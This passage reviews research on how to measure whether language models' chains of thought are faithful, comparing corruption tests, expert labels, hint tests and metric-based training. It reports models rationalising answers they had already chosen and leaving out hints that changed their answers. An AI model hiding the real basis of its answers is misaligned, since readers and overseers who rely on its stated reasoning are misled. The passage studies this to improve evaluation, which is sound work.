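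Later papers have adopted these findings unevenly. Resck and colleagues use the signed change in probability, alongside a logarithmic version and a yes-or-no version. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) cite their benchmark as the reason for using a single set of three dots as filler, but they score the test by whether the answer changes. Their evidence for the single filler came from continuous scores. With a fixed filler, the yes-or-no test must give the same result for any two explanations that lead to the same answer, so every such pair would tie on the benchmark.

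*CASE* (2026), a paper on making chains of thought more faithful, also uses the yes-or-no form and reports the share of 500 answers that change. Ties matter less here because this share is an average and isn't used to choose between two explanations of one answer. Resck and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.67 among their three scoring methods.

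## Do other tests agree, and what follows for claims about faithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava's labels come from edited models, and their 2025 ranking of metrics changed when they switched editing methods or let the model write its own explanations. Other researchers have labelled chains of thought without editing the model. Their results only partly match that ranking, and they raise the question of how much a chain of thought must include to count as faithful.

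### Labels from human annotators

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Four models wrote the chains in answer to questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. The experts worked separately, then discussed the chains they disagreed on or were unsure about, and discarded those they could not settle. They judged about a third of the chains unfaithful.

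Unlike most explanations in Zaman and Srivastava's test, these explanations come from the models under study and answer ordinary questions. But the experts could see only the text. They looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, the most common sign, and reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. A model that skips a step in its text may also have skipped it in its computation, in which case the chain is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that human ratings measure plausibility applies here too. The experts' final labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this agreement was measured after their discussions and does not show that the labels are right.

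Shen and colleagues tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains, including three of the four corruption tests but not Filler Tokens or CC-SHAP. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that get flagged. A perfect score is 100. The table averages the scores over the four models.

| Method | Logic | Facts | Mathematics | Biology | All |
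|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Mistakes | 40 | 46 | 52 | 41 | 45 |
| Early Answering | 42 | 42 | 31 | 49 | 41 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 | 45 | 31 | 43 | 40 |
| A language model as judge | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 62 |
| Random guessing | 31 | 35 | 25 | 37 | 32 |

Adding Mistakes beats Early Answering, the reverse of their order in Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment. The lead comes entirely from mathematics, since Early Answering averages 44 on the other three subjects and Adding Mistakes 42. Shen and colleagues point out that a corruption test is informative only if it damages a step that mattered. Most steps matter in mathematics, but in other subjects the model can often answer without the damaged step.

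The conflict with the 2025 ranking is also smaller than it looks, because the ranking varies by model. Early Answering beat Adding Mistakes on all four of Zaman and Srivastava's tasks with Gemma, but lost on three of the four with Qwen. FaithCoT-Bench includes Qwen2.5-7B but no Gemma model, and Adding Mistakes leads 47 to 40 there with Qwen.

None of the corruption tests did well. Since about a third of the chains are unfaithful, a method that flagged every chain would get an F1 of about 49 on the pooled data. This is only a rough baseline, because the table averages separate scores for each model and subject. The best method uses a language model to read the chain and judge it. But this judge reads the same text as the experts and may rely on the same signs, so it could lead because it imitates human readers well, even if it has no more information than they do about how the model reached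 its answer.

### Faithfulness and correct answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed the FaithCoT-Bench labels using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. AUROC has the same scale as diagnosticity, with 0.5 for random scoring, but it compares chains from different questions, so anything that varies between questions can affect it.

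One such thing is whether the answer is right. In the version of the data that Angdembay and colleagues used, 69% of the unfaithful chains led to wrong answers, compared with 52% in an earlier version. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.70, higher than any of the metrics they computed from the text or the model's probabilities. Some of this may come from the labelling, since the experts could probably tell which answers were wrong.

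The benchmark's step-removal metric did worse than chance, at 0.35. It deletes one step at a time and averages the absolute change in the answer's probability, and a larger change counts as more faithful. Among chains with correct answers, the average change was 0.230 for those the experts called faithful and 0.405 for those they called rationalisations. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that has written a justification for an answer it could not otherwise reach cannot.

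If they are right, this is a problem for any test that gives a higher score when the answer depends on the text, because that dependence may be weakest where the model reasoned best. However, the 0.35 figure does not apply directly to the four corruption tests, because deleting one step is a milder change than replacing the whole chain with dots, and the metric uses the absolute change in probability, which Zaman and Srivastava stopped using.

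Angdembay and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge the chains without showing it the correct answers. This was the best method they tried, but its AUROC was 0.83 on chains that led to right answers and only 0.68 on chains that led to wrong ones, which included most of the unfaithful chains.

### Labels from the design of the task

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva avoid both editing and human judgement in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026). Their benchmark, BonaFide, uses tasks where the model's output can show which intermediate computations must have happened, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that covers this research. A chain of thought that describes a different computation is then unfaithful.

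Angdembay and colleagues summarise the result as below-chance AUROCs for perturbation metrics, which include the corruption tests. This agrees with what they found for step removal on human labels, and the agreement is more convincing because the two kinds of label have little in common. According to the thesis, however, such labels remain tied to particular tasks and constructions. Most questions allow several routes to the same answer, and for those the output does not show which route the model took.

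### Is a chain of thought that omits a hint unfaithful?

Another common test, the Biasing Features metric, adds a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its chain of thought does not mention the professor, the test counts the chain as unfaithful. This test has a firmer causal basis than human labels, because the model's switch shows that the hint affected its answer.

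That holds only if the model would not have switched answers without the hint. Angdembay and colleagues used a version of this test in which the model first got a question wrong, then right after a hint. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B the same questions again without the hint, it solved 59% of them, because its answers varied from one attempt to the next.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava avoided this problem by always taking the model's most likely output. They tested three small models on three sets of questions, hinting at the answer with a professor's opinion, metadata in the prompt, or black squares next to an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful. They argue that many of these chains are only incomplete, because a short text cannot include everything that influenced an answer.

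As their first piece of evidence, they ran the yes-or-no form of Filler Tokens on the flagged chains. In some settings more than half of the chains passed, but with Gemma 3 4B on StrategyQA none did under the professor hint (0 of 83) or the metadata hint (0 of 156). Their counts for the three small models add up to 1,542 passes out of 5,588, or 28%. The highest pass rate with two larger models was 72%.

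They chose Filler Tokens because it tests whether the chain of thought contributed to the answer. They do not cite its first place in their 2025 ranking as a reason, so the doubts about that ranking matter less here.

But a chain of thought can contribute to an answer and still mislead a reader, as some of Zaman and Srivastava's own examples do. After a hint, one model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay unobstructed, which let it argue for the hinted answer. Other chains introduced false statements. A reader would see the bad argument without learning that the hint prompted it.

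The same difficulty affects their mediation analysis. They took the chain that a model wrote when given the hint, put it into a prompt without the hint, and measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer. With the professor hint, the change was significant for every small model on every set of questions, so the text carries some of the hint's influence. This is good evidence that the chains affect the answers, but weaker evidence against rationalisation, since a text that argues for an answer should make that answer more likely whatever led the model to write it.

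In their remaining experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint, counting only chains that end in the hinted answer. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma at *k* = 16, but with the other two hints it hardly rose for most of the small models. They take the rise as a sign that the hint shaped the reasoning all along, though the model only sometimes mentioned it. They think the contrast between the hints counts against the simpler explanation that the model is just occasionally faithful.

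The simpler explanation fits the contrast too. If every chain has the same independent probability *q* of mentioning the hint, then

chance of at least one mention in 16 chains = 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁶

The chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts reaches 0.9 when *q*, the chance per attempt, is only 0.13. On the ARC-Easy questions, Gemma mentioned the professor in 246 of the 1,427 cases where it switched, or 17%. It mentioned the metadata in 10 of 2,282, or 0.4%, and at that rate the chance after 16 attempts is still only 0.07. These rates alone would produce roughly the same two curves, so the curves are little help in explaining why the hint is usually missing. Someone who reads a single chain would also miss any mention that appeared only in the other fifteen.

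### The opposing case

The title of Zaman and Srivastava's paper is a reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025). Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret models, and argue that this trust is misplaced. They count a chain as faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and it states all the relevant causes of the answer. They do not require a record of every internal computation, but they say explicitly that a chain can affect the answer without being faithful, because it may leave out relevant steps.

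By this standard, a chain of thought that passes Filler Tokens but omits the hint is causal but still unfaithful. The two sides could accept the same measurements and disagree only about whether faithfulness includes completeness. Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument on the hint test, because the hint changed the answer and leaving it out is hard to excuse as compression. Zaman and Srivastava's narrower claim, that a missing mention does not make the rest of the chain false, is better supported. They also state that they do not claim all chains of thought are faithful.

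The case against chains of thought does not depend only on hints. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction. Some of the computation behind the answer must have happened outside the text. Showing that hint tests are too strict does not explain such a case.

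### Training models to score higher

The choice of metric matters in practice because researchers now train models to produce more faithful chains of thought and use these metrics to measure success. *CASE*, for example, measures its gains with Filler Tokens and Early Answering. Training that makes a model rely more on its chain of thought should raise both scores, so gains on both are weaker confirmation than gains on two unrelated tests would be.

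*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests whether such gains carry over to other metrics. Its method, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought for each question and scores them with one metric. It then trains the model on the highest-scoring chain, in some runs contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one, and scores the trained model with the other metrics. The experiments cover three models and two sets of questions.

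Training on one corruption test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the first set of questions and 51 of 72 on the second. In the remaining third of comparisons, a model trained to look more faithful on one test scored the same or worse on another.

The study also uses an unlearning metric, which changes the model's weights instead of the text. The model is made to unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step at a time, and the score is the share of steps for which this changes the answer. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, training on Filler Tokens raised this score by 0.040, about 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning metric directly. Training on Adding Mistakes raised it by only 0.010. This very different kind of test therefore gives modest support to Filler Tokens, although a gain of 0.040 means that unlearning changed the answer for only about four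 more steps in every hundred. Training on the unlearning metric also improved the text-based metrics in 47 of 55 comparisons.

Two metrics can rise together because they track faithfulness or because they share a bias, so this evidence doesn't establish which metric is right. It does show that the meaning of "we made the model more faithful" can depend on the metric.

### What to ask of a reported score

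What it means to say that, for example, 70% of a model's explanations are faithful depends on what an explanation had to do to pass the test. Passing Filler Tokens means that the answer depended on the explanation's text. Finding out whether a model is hiding a reason requires a test designed to detect that reason.

The percentage can also leave out many cases, so the number excluded is worth checking. After a hint, Llama 3 8B often wrote empty or broken chains, which Zaman and Srivastava excluded. Its Filler Tokens score for the metadata hint on OpenBookQA is based on 16 of 368 chains.

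A test's settings can affect its result as much as the model does. When Zaman and Srivastava tuned the unlearning test for Gemma on ARC-Easy, the share of chains counted as faithful rose from 3% with the gentlest unlearning to 100% with the harshest, which also did the most damage by their control measure. They chose a setting in between. A percentage like this means little unless the setting and its side effects are reported with it.

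A score also has to be compared with something. Random guessing is too easy a baseline for a detector of unfaithful explanations if knowing which answers are wrong is enough to get an AUROC of 0.70. If the developers trained the model on the metric they report, the change in its score on a different kind of test is more informative.
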